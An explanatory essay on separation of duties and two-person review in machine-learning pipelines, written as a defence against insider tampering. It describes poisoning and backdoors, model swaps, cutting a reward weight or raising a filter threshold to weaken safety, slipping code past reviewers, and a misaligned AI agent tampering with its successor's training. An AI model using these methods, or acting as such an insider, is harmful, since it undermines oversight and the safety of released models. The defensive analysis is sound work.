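# Separation of duties in machine-learning pipelines: how to stop one person from completing a harmful change alone

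## What separation of duties means, and how a model gets made

Separation of duties means dividing a process among people so that no one of them can complete it alone. Bookkeepers used it long before computers. In most offices, the employee who orders goods does not also approve the payment, because someone who did both could invent a supplier, order nothing and collect the money. When a colleague controls the payment, a thief has to deceive or recruit that colleague, who may also catch honest errors in the order. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *Separation of Duty (SOD)* gives the example of payroll, where the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it.

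The same reasoning applies to making and releasing a machine-learning model. Many people at a developer have access to part of the process, and one person with broad enough permissions could change how a system behaves for millions of users.

Least privilege is a different rule from separation of duties, though the two are usually used together. It means giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs, and an administrator can check it one account at a time. Separation of duties concerns how tasks are combined. Suppose a small firm defines a clerk's job as both ordering and paying. The clerk needs both permissions, so the firm complies with least privilege, but the clerk can still steal unless the firm splits the job between two people.

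Two-person control is a narrower form of separation of duties in which a single operation goes through only when two authorised people agree to it, as when a large bank transfer needs two signatures. An organisation can enforce separation statically, by declaring two roles incompatible so that nobody may hold both, or dynamically, at the moment someone tries to act. The NIST glossary classes the two-person rule as dynamic. Any authorised user may go first, and any other authorised user may go second. Two colleagues with identical permissions can therefore approve each other's operations all year, whereas a static split would bar both of them from ever holding the approver's role. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue from which US federal agencies draw their security requirements, suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.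 It also warns that waiting for a second person could do harm in an emergency.

The computing literature on this goes back about fifty years. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) listed eight design principles for secure systems, including "separation of privilege" and, as a separate entry, least privilege. Separation of privilege is the principle that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one, because different people can hold the keys. Then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only when two people give the correct command.

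In today's terms, those examples are closer to two-person control. The bookkeepers' version entered computer security in a 1987 paper by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, which compared military and commercial practice. Military systems had concentrated on keeping secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care at least as much about protecting their records from corruption. In their model, users may change important data only through certified programs, and the person who certifies a program may not run it. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records that specialists met for three days that October in response to the paper.

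The principle's current official form is control AC-5 in the NIST catalogue, which NIST left unchanged when it updated other controls in August 2025. An organisation must identify and document the duties that need separating, then set access permissions to match. NIST adds that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit logs. It advises organisations to look across all their systems at once, because permissions that are harmless in each system can together violate the separation. This advice suits machine learning, where the data store, the training cluster and the serving system often have separate permission lists and administrators. AC-5 does not specify which duties to separate, so a model developer has to work that out from how a model gets made.

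### From raw text to a running model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to predict text. A training program sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the model's predictions fit a body of examples. Developers constantly repeat steps, but the work has a recognisable order.

Making a model begins with collecting data. Data engineers and researchers gather web pages, public code, licensed text and, increasingly, text that other models wrote. They then filter out duplicates, junk and anything that looks malicious. One person at this stage could slip documents into the collection, or weaken a filter so that documents planted elsewhere get through. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend. Outsiders can attempt it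 too, by publishing text where a developer's crawlers will find it, but they cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a study of model tampering for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text over trillions of fragments. A large run occupies thousands of processors for weeks or months. Researchers choose the settings and infrastructure engineers keep the machines working. They launch the job, but it usually runs under a service identity, an account that belongs to a program and has its own permissions. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that a crash does not destroy the work. A single researcher or engineer could alter the training code, change a number in a configuration file or point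 the job at a different dataset. Someone who can write to the checkpoint store could replace the file the run will resume from.

Pre-training produces a model that continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, and post-training makes it a useful one. Staff first train it further on example answers. Then, typically, the model produces its own answers, people or other models grade them, and the training program adjusts the weights to favour answers that graded well. The datasets are far smaller than in pre-training and mostly private. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that an attacker generally needs inside access to poison them, with exceptions such as the thumbs-up ratings that users give. They think an insider is also more likely to succeed, because an insider can study the filters and write examples that will pass. They suspect that developers vet this data less strictly than web text because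 they are mainly worried about outsiders. This is a judgement about likelihood and is not based on measurements. If it is right, post-training is the stage where one employee could most easily do serious harm.

An evaluation team then measures what the candidate model can do and how readily it helps with dangerous requests. Evaluators have little need to change the model, but one of them could mislead colleagues about it by editing the test questions, changing the pass mark or testing a different checkpoint from the one due for release.

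Promotion is the step that makes a trained model the version users or staff receive. It can be as simple as a release engineer copying the weights into the production store and updating the entry that names the current version. Anyone able to do this alone could install entirely different weights, trained elsewhere for another purpose. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap attack. Earlier checks don't protect against it, because the model in use is not the one people reviewed.

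The last stage is serving, in which production machines load the weights and answer requests. The operator places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of any user's message. Serving engineers and product staff routinely edit these instructions, and an edit takes effect without retraining or new weights. xAI blamed unauthorised edits for episodes of misbehaviour by its chatbot Grok in 2025.

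A developer trains many more models than it releases. The production path is the data, code, jobs, stores and settings used to make and serve a released model. A researcher's throwaway experiment is outside this path unless someone later uses a dataset or checkpoint from it to make a released model. This happens often, because a successful experiment is the natural starting point for the next release.

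### Two kinds of harm, and the insiders who could cause them

Banerjee and Aarne divide harmful changes into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Subversion gives the model behaviour that serves the attacker. The crudest form of subversion is a steady political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the behaviour appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a coding model might write sound programs for everyone except one government agency, whose naming conventions act as the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about what they call a secret loyalty, in which the model works towards the attacker's ends across many situations without needing a trigger. In early 2026, they expected models to become capable of this soon.

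Banerjee and Aarne regard sabotage as the easier of the two to detect, since benchmark scores fall and a damaged checkpoint shows a sudden jump in error against the logged history. This is true of crude damage to a previously healthy run, but less so when an engineer makes a run slightly worse from its first day, because there is no healthy history to compare with and nobody knows what score the model should have reached. They also treat bugs planted in the training infrastructure as outside their scope, though quite plausible. Those bugs still matter for separation of duties. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoored models, cites press accounts of an intern at ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged training by manipulating code.

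For a model developer, an insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, or an outsider using the account of someone with that access. The definition in *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) also includes former staff and people who do damage by accident. The guide draws on more than 3,000 incidents across many industries, and one of its 22 recommended practices combines separation of duties with least privilege. The incidents all ended in a conviction or a finding of liability, so they are better evidence of how insiders act than of how many there are.

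The obvious case is a malicious employee, usually motivated by grievance, ideology or recruitment by a foreign intelligence service. Banerjee and Aarne rate attacks by insiders as moderately likely and attacks by states as more likely, but the categories overlap when a state recruits an employee. Junior engineers handle the data and the weights every day. Executives seldom do, but they can often override security controls, explain unusual access as business need and influence the people who review them. If a scheme separates duties among engineers but lets one executive waive the rules, that executive can still make a harmful change alone. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers acknowledge that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service.

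A permission system treats an outsider using a stolen account the same as the employee who owns it. In the scenario that opens *AI Integrity*, foreign operatives trick several pre-training engineers into giving up their credentials, then use the access to learn how the company filters its data. Separation of duties helps against this kind of attacker, whereas background checks on staff do not. If no single account can complete a harmful change, the thief needs more than one, and their combined permissions must allow the change.

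AI agents are the newest kind of insider. Developers let agents write code, edit configurations and launch jobs, and some agents do this with the permissions of the engineer who started them. Banerjee and Aarne's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) applies the idea of insider risk, the harmful misuse of authorised access, to models whose goals differ from what people intended. An agent without such goals could also do damage if someone planted instructions in a file it reads. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly worried that a misaligned model that helps to build its successor would have ample opportunity to tamper with the successor's training unless something prevented it.

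### Why software controls do not carry over whole

Software companies have dealt with untrustworthy employees and stolen accounts for years, and model developers should build on their methods. *Deploying Code*, by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues, a chapter in Google's guide to building secure systems, describes how code usually reaches production. An engineer checks code into a shared repository, an automated system builds a program from it, tests run, and the program goes into service. A second engineer must review every change, so nobody can submit one alone. The production machines accept only programs that come with proof that they went through these steps. Part of that proof is provenance, a signed record of the inputs, process and system that produced a file.

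Code review works because a program's behaviour comes from its source code, which a competent colleague can read. Reviewers can still miss a harmful instruction, but it is in the code they are reading.

A harmful change to a model need not appear in the code. The code for a post-training job reads examples from a dataset and adjusts the model's weights to fit them. That code is the same whether the examples teach the model to write secure programs or to plant a flaw whenever a certain company's name appears, so two engineers could check every line, correctly find nothing wrong, and still approve a harmful job. Banerjee and Aarne note that security tools can flag a malicious code modification, while poisoned data becomes part of what the model has learned.

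Examining the finished model does not make up for this. Spradlin and colleagues note that it can be hard to judge even an ordinary program safe by inspecting the built file, which is why they want a record leading back to the source. A model's weights are harder to judge because they are billions of numbers, with no line of code that corresponds to a behaviour. Question-and-answer testing can miss a backdoor, since a backdoored model answers normally until it meets the trigger. Techniques for examining the weights sometimes expose a backdoor that this testing misses, but they give no general assurance. A software company that suspects tampering can also rebuild the program from source and compare the two files. This is difficult with a model because training runs do not ordinarily repeat exactly, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out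 foul play. A frontier run also costs far too much to repeat as a check.

Much of the control used in ordinary software engineering remains useful. Review still catches malicious training code, and signed records can still show that the weights in production came from the approved run, though not that the model learned nothing harmful during it. To prevent harmful training, a developer depends much more heavily on knowing who could change the data, the training job and the checkpoints, and on making sure that no one person could do so alone.

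## Dividing permissions so that no one holds a complete path

A developer can check whether one person could make a harmful change alone by comparing each person's permissions with those each harmful change would require. The developer lists the permissions on the production path, lists every set that would be enough for a harmful change, and assigns roles so that nobody holds a whole set.

Suppose a twelve-person lab trains and serves one language model. Its production path has seven permissions: add data, merge training code (put a change into the shared copy that production runs use), launch a production run, write to the checkpoint store, sign evaluation results, edit deployment settings or the system prompt, and approve release. A real developer would have many more, but seven are enough to show how the method works and where it fails.

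Listing the harmful sets takes the most thought, because somebody has to imagine the attacks. The lab might come up with these:

| Harmful change | Permissions that suffice |
|---|---|
| Plant a backdoor through poisoned data | add data; launch a production run; approve release |
| Plant a backdoor through altered training code | merge training code; launch a production run; approve release |
| Swap the trained weights for others | write to the checkpoint store; approve release |
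| Release a model that failed its safety tests | sign evaluation results; approve release |
| Ruin a run by damaging the checkpoint it resumes from | write to the checkpoint store |
| Change the released model's behaviour through its system prompt | edit deployment settings or the system prompt |

Someone who poisons the training data doesn't need permission to sign evaluation results, because a backdoored model can pass honestly run tests. A saboteur who damages a checkpoint doesn't need the model to be released, because the harm is done once the training run is ruined. So sabotage will often require fewer permissions than subversion.

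The table counts launching and approving as obstacles to the poisoner, which assumes that the people who do them check what they are launching and approving, and would refuse if something were wrong. If the engineer who launches runs accepts whatever is in the data store, and the person who approves releases looks only at benchmark scores, a data engineer can poison the data and have two honest colleagues unknowingly train and release the model. Dividing permissions gives those colleagues the power to stop a harmful change, but they also need a way to notice it.

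Before the lab divides anything, its head of research can add data, launch runs and approve releases, because she set up the first systems and nobody has taken a permission away from her since. She could poison the model alone, and so could anyone who stole her password. She therefore keeps the right to approve releases and gives up the other two. The lab ends up with these roles:

| Role | People | Permissions |
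|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | 3 | add data |
| Researcher | 4 | merge training code |
| Infrastructure engineer | 2 | launch a production run; write to the checkpoint store |
| Evaluator | 1 | sign evaluation results |
| Product engineer | 1 | edit deployment settings or the system prompt |
| Head of research | 1 | approve release |

Poisoning the data now takes three people, and swapping the weights takes two. But acting alone, either infrastructure engineer can still ruin a run, and the product engineer can still rewrite the system prompt.

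### The rule, and how hard it is to check

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, gave the rule an exact form. Take a task that requires n permissions, p₁ to pₙ, and choose a number k that is greater than 1 and no greater than n. The task must take at least k people, so no group of k − 1 people may hold all n permissions between them. In symbols, for every choice of people u₁, …, uₖ₋₁:

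perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}

With k = 2, nobody can complete the task alone, and with k = 3, no two people can complete it together either. The lab's roles satisfy k = 3 for poisoned data. Suppose an infrastructure engineer starts helping the data team and receives permission to add data. The lab still satisfies k = 2, because the engineer can't approve a release, but it no longer satisfies k = 3, because the engineer and the head of research together hold all three permissions. A developer can choose a different k for each harmful change, presumably a higher one where the harm is worse.

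Checking the rule is easy when k = 2. A program compares each person's permissions with the set, which takes twelve comparisons in the lab and a thousand in a company of a thousand people. When k = 3, the program has to check every pair, which means 66 pairs in the lab and 499,500 in the company. When k = 4, the company has about 166 million groups of three to check.

Li and colleagues proved that the general problem, with k of any size, is coNP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once someone has identified it, but no known method can quickly rule out violations in every case. Their proof uses the set covering problem, which is to decide whether a fixed number of sets from a collection can together contain every item on a list. Here the items are permissions, and each set is the permissions one person holds. A developer who only wants to stop lone insiders and single stolen accounts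 doesn't have to solve the general problem.

Many access systems enforce separation less directly, by having administrators declare certain roles incompatible. Administrators can easily check that nobody holds two incompatible roles, but it is harder to verify that these restrictions will always prevent one person from completing the task alone, even as people join or change jobs. Li and colleagues proved that this verification problem is coNP-complete even when the policy requires only two people (k = 2) and every incompatibility is between two roles.

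Declaring two roles incompatible may not keep their permissions apart, because people can get the same permission from more than one role. Suppose a lab declares that a data engineer may not also be head of research. Only data engineers can add data, so no one person can both add poisoned data and approve a release. Later, an administrator lets researchers add data too, because they write examples for post-training. One researcher then joins the infrastructure rota and stands in for the head of research during her leave. He can now add data, launch a run and approve the release. The access system allows this because he is not a data engineer and so has not broken the rule.

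Even so, as Li and colleagues point out, a developer can translate the hard question into a standard logic problem for which good solving programs exist. The lab has six roles, so there are only 64 combinations to check. A simpler precaution is to ignore the declared incompatibilities and repeat the k = 2 comparison on the actual staff whenever anyone's role, or any role's permissions, change. This takes little computation even in a large company.

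### Static and dynamic separation

All of this is static separation. Under dynamic separation, the system keeps a history of each task, lets any authorised person take any step, and then bars that person from the other steps of the same task. This is convenient in a small lab because an engineer can prepare the data for one model and approve the release of another.

Static separation can fail when people change jobs. Li and colleagues give the example of an employee who orders goods, loses the right to order, gains the right to authorise payments, and then pays for his own order. In the lab, an infrastructure engineer might replace a checkpoint in March, become head of research in April and approve the resulting model in May. If he gave up his old permissions when he moved, he would never have held both sets at once, and every static check would have passed.

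Li and colleagues suggest either cancelling unfinished tasks when someone loses a permission or keeping a history of those tasks. A lab can't sensibly abandon a training run each time an engineer transfers, so it needs the history. Months can pass between collecting data and releasing the model trained on it, so people have more time to change roles partway through a task than they do in purchasing. The lab could bar people from approving any model that contains their own earlier work.

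The word "dynamic" can also mislead buyers of access software. In the American standard for role-based access, it means that two roles can't be active in the same login session. Li and colleagues argue that this doesn't separate duties, because a user can log in under one role, do half the task, log out, and log back in under the other role to finish it.

### Where one permission is enough

The formal rule requires k to be greater than 1 and no greater than the number of permissions, so no valid k exists when a harmful change takes only one permission. For example, anyone with the right to edit the system prompt can misuse it alone, no matter how the lab assigns that right. Giving it to a second product engineer only adds another person who could do so.

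Splitting roles therefore fails here, and the lab needs two-person control over the permission itself. It can replace the right to edit with a right to propose edits and a right to approve them. The harmful change then requires two permissions, and the rule with k = 2 applies again. In a static version, the product engineer proposes edits and the head of research approves them. In a dynamic version, the product engineer and two researchers each hold both rights, but the system stops them from approving their own edits.

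The dynamic version seems better for a lab this small, because work can continue when one of the three people is ill. But it depends on reliably identifying users, since someone who controls two accounts can propose an edit from one and approve it from the other.

The checkpoint store needs a different solution because the training program writes to it and people seldom have to. The lab can take write permission away from the infrastructure engineers, give it to the program's service identity, and require two people for the occasional manual repair. In principle, nobody can then ruin a run alone by damaging its checkpoint.

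### Hidden paths

Li and colleagues assume that having one permission never implies having another. In a training pipeline it often does, so a division of permissions may exist only on paper.

Anyone who controls a job's code can do whatever the job's service identity can do. For example, the lab hasn't given researchers permission to overwrite checkpoints, but the training program has that permission and researchers write its code. A researcher can therefore overwrite an old checkpoint by merging a few lines into the program. If the lab runs everything under one powerful identity, which is the quickest way to set up a cluster, a researcher's code might also be able to alter the data store or the production settings.

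If one infrastructure engineer manages the lab's permissions alone, he can give himself any role in the table. He effectively holds all seven permissions, as does anyone who can reset his password. Following NIST's advice to keep such administrators away from the audit logs would help colleagues find out what he did, but wouldn't prevent it.

Permission to launch production runs can also be an overlooked way for one person to complete a harmful change alone. If the person who launches a run may choose any version of the code, including one on their own laptop, they don't need the right to merge.

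To allow for hidden paths, the lab has to work out what permissions each person could obtain as well as those they hold. It starts with a person's listed permissions, adds everything those would let the person reach, and repeats this until nothing new appears. It then compares the result with the harmful sets. Suppose a researcher is standing in for the head of research. His listed permissions let him merge training code and approve releases, which do not complete any row of the table. But merging code gives him a way to write to the checkpoint store, so he can swap the weights and approve the swap.

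The lab can shorten these paths by giving each run its own service identity that writes only to that run's folder, so that code from an experiment can't touch a production checkpoint. It can also build production runs only from merged code and require two people to grant a role. It can't completely close the path from training code to checkpoints, because each run has to write its own. Merging code for a production run therefore needs a second person too, even though merging looked harmless by itself in the table.

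In a large organisation nobody can trace every path by hand. Computer scientists use the term "safety problem" for the question of whether someone could ever obtain access they shouldn't have. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan and Ray, 2025) examines this problem for next-generation access control, a newer model for managing permissions, and shows that it is coNP-complete under mild assumptions. Under further realistic assumptions, the paper's algorithm did far better than trying every possibility, but real examples of mutually exclusive attributes pushed it close to its worst case. Access systems usually express separation of duties through mutual exclusion, so the rules that make a system safer can also make its safety slower to check.

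### Rules that nobody can satisfy

A lab can also divide its permissions so thoroughly that work stops. Suppose anyone in the lab may propose a change to the training data, but only an infrastructure engineer may launch the run, only the evaluator may sign the results, and only the head of research may approve the release. A different person must do each step. The evaluator notices that the model gives poor advice about drug doses, so she writes some corrective examples and proposes adding them. She may not sign the results for a model that contains her own change, and nobody else is allowed to sign them, so the lab can never release her correction.

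Wang and Li studied the general form of this difficulty, the workflow satisfiability problem, in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*. The problem is to decide whether a valid plan exists, meaning one that assigns an authorised person to each step without breaking any rule. In the lab, there is a valid plan when a data engineer proposes a change, but not when the evaluator or the head of research does. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) treats the lack of a valid plan as a denial of service, the same harm that an attacker causes by making a system unavailable.

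Wang and Li proved that the problem is NP-complete once the rules can require different people for different steps. It then includes the problem of colouring a network so that no two connected points share a colour, with steps as the points and people as the colours. The hard networks have many more steps than people, which Wang and Li note is rare in practice. If a process has k steps, someone is always free to do any step that has at least k qualified people, so only the steps with fewer need checking. In the lab's four-step process, those are launching, evaluating and approving. A computer could also try all 20,736 ways of assigning twelve people to four steps.

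With only two evaluators, a lab can't release a change made by one while the other is away. It needs three to cover one absence. Wang and Li distinguish between people who are missing before the work begins, people who leave partway and don't return, and people who come and go. A training run that lasts for weeks has to continue through all three kinds of absence, so a plan that works at the start may stop working before the run ends.

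A rule that nobody can satisfy is also a security problem, because people under pressure will find a way round it. The obvious way is for the head of research to borrow the evaluator's permission for a week. She would then hold one of the harmful sets of permissions that the lab divided its roles to prevent, and could both sign false results and approve the release. Training a second evaluator before the need arises would be safer.

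Wang and Li add that two different people may not be independent. Their model lets an organisation rule out pairs with a conflict of interest, such as close relatives. This makes the general problem harder to solve, though still manageable for a process with few steps. It helps only against collusion between pairs the organisation has listed.

### The ByteDance case

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu. The story became public that October, when posts on Chinese social media alleged that an intern had injected code into the company's training system and caused up to $10 million in damage (Fortune, 2024).

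ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training of a research project in its commercialisation technology team. 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) reports that the company called claims of more than 8,000 affected training chips and multimillion-dollar losses seriously exaggerated, and TechNode (2024) reports that it said its official projects and other business were unaffected. 申妈的朋友圈's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) describes an internal notice from that November in which ByteDance accused the intern, Tian Keyu, of writing and altering code to attack training jobs in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources.

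ByteDance sued in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, plus expenses and a public apology. The court of first instance awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

Tian admitted on a podcast that month that he had used a program GPT wrote for him to stall or stop another intern's jobs, about five times in about ten days. He denied poisoning anything, and said he was retaliating against a colleague who took computing resources from others and shut down their programs. Former colleagues alleged in a document that began circulating soon afterwards that the sabotage affected two projects over about four months. They also alleged that they found altered code in PyTorch, a standard training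 library, on a colleague's machine, and that only Tian and the machine's owner had logged in to it. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to these allegations when 凤凰网科技 published its article.

The accounts disagree about how long the interference lasted and what it did, but in all of them an intern could interfere with a job that belonged to someone else. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) reports that Tian also said the other intern had administrator rights and so could stop colleagues' programs more openly. If this is true, at least two interns could interfere with colleagues' work.

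The useful way to divide permissions would have been between a job's owner and everyone else. Team members could have had full control of their own jobs, while a separate operations team handled requests to stop or change anyone else's. On Tian's account, this alone would have prevented what he did. Separating the right to train a model from the right to release it would have made no difference, because a saboteur doesn't need to release a model.

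If the former colleagues are right, the altered library was on the machine where the job ran, so a second person reviewing changes to the shared code might never have seen it. Preventing this would have required each job to start from a sealed copy of approved code, on machines where colleagues couldn't log in and edit it. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) reports that, according to the former colleagues, one affected project also kept some of its training inputs on a server that the whole group shared. Shared storage needs separate write permissions for each project.

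ByteDance described the affected work as research, which a developer could leave out if it lists permissions only for its production path. The list should at least include any machine, library or data store that experiments share with production runs, because someone who can alter it for an experiment can also alter it for the released model.

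## Two-person review of code, configuration and system prompts

Permissions that one person could misuse alone, such as merging training code or editing the system prompt, need two-person review, in which someone other than the author reads and approves each change. If the review rule is carelessly designed, a determined author can get around it in several ways, such as getting a harmless change approved and then altering it, or briefly switching the rule off if he is an administrator.

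SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public specification for protecting software from tampering, sets out what a review rule needs to close these routes. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a Source track with four levels for managing changes to source code (SLSA, 2025). At Level 1, an organisation keeps its code in a version control system, which stores every saved version. At Level 2, nobody can rewrite the history, and the system issues a record of who changed what and when. At Level 3, the system enforces whatever rules the organisation has set for changes. Level 4 adds two-person review.

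SLSA's contributors disagreed for some time about whether to include two-person review, because a project with a single maintainer can hardly comply. According to SLSA's account of the drafting, they included it because it was the strongest control available against many of the ways to slip a harmful change into source code. They put it in the highest of four levels so that small projects could still reach the other three. A model developer with a dozen staff has enough people to review changes.

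### The Level 4 rule, clause by clause

SLSA's *Source* requires two different trusted people to agree to a change before it enters a protected branch. A branch is a named line of successive versions of a project's files, and a protected branch accepts changes only under set conditions. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The two are usually the author and one reviewer, but if the author is an outsider, two trusted people must review the change. This rule stops an engineer from putting code straight into the branch that production runs use, though SLSA lets organisations exempt some automated programs. The rule fails if one engineer controls two accounts, and SLSA leaves it to the organisation to prevent that.

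The approval must cover the final version of the change. Suppose a researcher proposes a faster way to load training data, and a colleague approves it. Before merging, the researcher adds three lines that skip every example of refusing a dangerous request. Under SLSA's rule, those lines need review too. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, uses the term "just-in-time attack" for deliberately adding dangerous code just before the merge in its guidance *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*.

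Approval also holds for only one context, such as a particular branch of a repository. In SLSA's example, an attacker copies a project, gets an accomplice to approve a change in the copy, and then offers the "reviewed" change to the original project. In a lab, a colleague might in good faith approve switching off a safety filter on an experimental branch, because the experiment measures what the filter does. The same edit would be harmful on the production branch, so somebody has to approve it again there.

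GitHub, a widely used service for storing and reviewing code, had a related weakness until June 2023. It combined approvals from separate pull requests, so a change could enter a protected branch without an approved pull request of its own, according to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023).

Reviewers must also have a readable view of what they are approving. For text, this means a comparison showing which lines the change adds and removes. SLSA's list of threats gives the example of an altered image file. If the review system displays only the file's raw data, the reviewer can't tell that the picture now contains a malicious message, so the system should display the picture. Machine-learning repositories can hold many files that are unreadable as raw data, including small saved models and compressed sets of examples.

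An attacker can hide malicious code from a reviewer, even in plain text, by putting two commits in one request, the first adding the code and the second removing it. The reviewer sees the overall difference, which contains nothing malicious, and approves. The malicious commit is now part of the branch's history. If the lab lets engineers launch production runs from any commit in that history, the attacker can launch one from the malicious commit. Squashing each approved request into a single commit prevents this, because the intermediate commits never enter the branch.

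The last requirement is continuous enforcement. An administrator could turn off protection, add a change and turn protection back on. SLSA therefore requires evidence that each control has operated without a break since a stated version. After a lapse, the period of continuous enforcement has to start again from a new version. This exposes the lapse to anyone who checks the records, provided the administrator can't falsify them, but it doesn't prevent the administrator from making the change.

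Code merged during the gap stays there after the count restarts, so colleagues need to go back and read it. They should also read code that predates the rule, because SLSA's claims don't cover those versions. A lab that adopts review in March could still be training with code that one person merged alone in January.

SLSA acknowledges that its two-person review rule doesn't address two trusted people who conspire, an author who disguises harmful code as an honest mistake, or a reviewer who approves without reading. It sets "security relevant properties" as the minimum for reviewers to cover, partly to avoid arguments about variable names. In a training pipeline, those properties must include anything that affects what the model learns or how evaluators test it.

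### How a repository enforces review

GitHub's *About protected branches* describes settings that implement much of two-person review. Once an administrator requires review, an author must open a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read and comment on. GitHub merges the request only after a set number of people with write permission have approved it.

An administrator can also require approval from a file's named owners. In the twelve-person lab, the evaluator might own the test questions and the pass marks, so that no researcher could change them without her agreement. Each file needs at least two owners, because GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, so a sole owner could never get her own edits approved. The list of owners is a file in the repository, so it needs owners too. Otherwise, an attacker could make himself the owner of the test questions in one request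 and approve an accomplice's changes to them in the next.

The ban on approving one's own pull request leaves a loophole. A reviewer with write permission can add their own code to a colleague's pull request and then approve it, because the colleague is still the author on record. GitHub has a setting that closes this loophole by requiring approval from someone other than the person who made the latest edit.

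Another setting cancels existing approvals whenever an edit changes the content of the request. GitHub recommends this setting for organisations that fear someone will add unapproved content to an approved request, as a developer worried about insiders would. It presents the latest-edit rule as a compromise for complicated requests with many reviewers, because that rule keeps earlier approvals in place. A developer worried about insiders can turn on both settings.

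All of these protections are optional, and by default they do not apply to administrators. An organisation can extend them to administrators, but anyone who can edit the rules can undo this. The lab therefore needs a second person to approve changes to the rules, or at least an audit log that the administrator can't alter.

A branch protection rule applies only to branches whose names match its pattern. If the pattern covers names containing "release" and an engineer calls the new production branch "prod-july", changes to that branch don't need review. Most unprotected branches exist because researchers need somewhere to try out ideas. The lab can leave those branches unprotected as long as its launch system blocks production runs from them.

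Many teams block a merge until automated tests pass, but on GitHub anyone with write permission can report a test as passed unless an administrator has specified which program's reports count. Anyone with write permission can also dismiss a reviewer's request for changes, unless an administrator has restricted that right.

Organisations also create gaps when they exempt some changes from review. SLSA describes a company that requires review for everything except documentation, which the company defines as any file whose name ends in ".md". An attacker hides a malicious program in a file called "help.md" without breaking the rule. At a model developer with the same exemption, an engineer could rewrite a chatbot's instructions without review and without disguising anything, because developers often keep system prompts in plain text files, some of which end in ".md".

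### Why configuration needs the same treatment

Researchers usually control a training run through configuration files, which let them change settings without rewriting the program. Spradlin and colleagues argue that configuration matters as much to security as code does, and that an organisation should save, review and test changes to it in the same way. They observe that even organisations that keep configuration under version control seldom review it as strictly as code. Engineers who would never build a production program from a private copy of the code may deploy a new setting without saving it to the repository or asking anyone to review it.

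Editing one number in a configuration file can change what a model learns. Data-mixture weights, for example, set how much of the training text comes from each source. Suppose a run uses 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and takes 0.1% of them, or 10 billion, from a certain web forum. If someone changes the forum's weight from 0.001 to 0.01, it supplies 100 billion. An insider who had planted documents on the forum would make them ten times as prominent in training, without adding any new data for the data-checking team to review.

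Reward settings have a similar effect in post-training. Suppose the training program scores each answer by its helpfulness h and its harmfulness s, both between 0 and 1, and combines them like this:

score = h − λs

The number λ sets how heavily harm counts. The model might answer a dangerous request in detail (h = 0.9, s = 0.8) or refuse it (h = 0.2, s = 0). With λ = 1, the detailed answer scores 0.1 and the refusal scores 0.2, so training favours refusing. With λ = 0.1, the detailed answer scores 0.82 and the refusal still scores 0.2, so someone who changes λ from 1 to 0.1 trains the model to help with dangerous requests.

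Safety filters and system prompts act while the model is in service. A filter might give each request a danger score from 0 to 1 and block anything above 0.5. If an engineer raises the threshold to 0.95, requests that score between the two get through immediately, but the lab can restore the old threshold just as quickly. Changes to mixture weights or reward settings can't be undone as quickly, because by the time anyone notices them, they have affected the trained model's weights. If reviewers make a mistake with those files, the lab could have to train the model again.

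An ordinary line-by-line comparison would show the reviewer both training edits, but neither looks alarming. A better review tool would calculate each edit's effects and display them next to it, such as how many tokens each source will now supply or which of two sample answers now scores higher. SLSA's requirement for a readable view seems to call for something like this, though its examples are about files that people can't read at all.

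Some settings never pass through the repository. An engineer may type a different value on the command line when launching a job, or change a threshold on a web page that controls the live service. Spradlin and colleagues recommend that deployment systems accept only reviewed configuration from version control. They say this is usually much easier than securing later changes by other means, which often takes a separate approval system. They concede that an organisation can't treat all configuration as code. For instance, if training becomes unstable overnight, the engineer on duty may need to lower the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The lab could approve a safe range in advance, let the engineer choose within it, and require a second person to approve any value outside it.

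### Edits to written behaviour specifications

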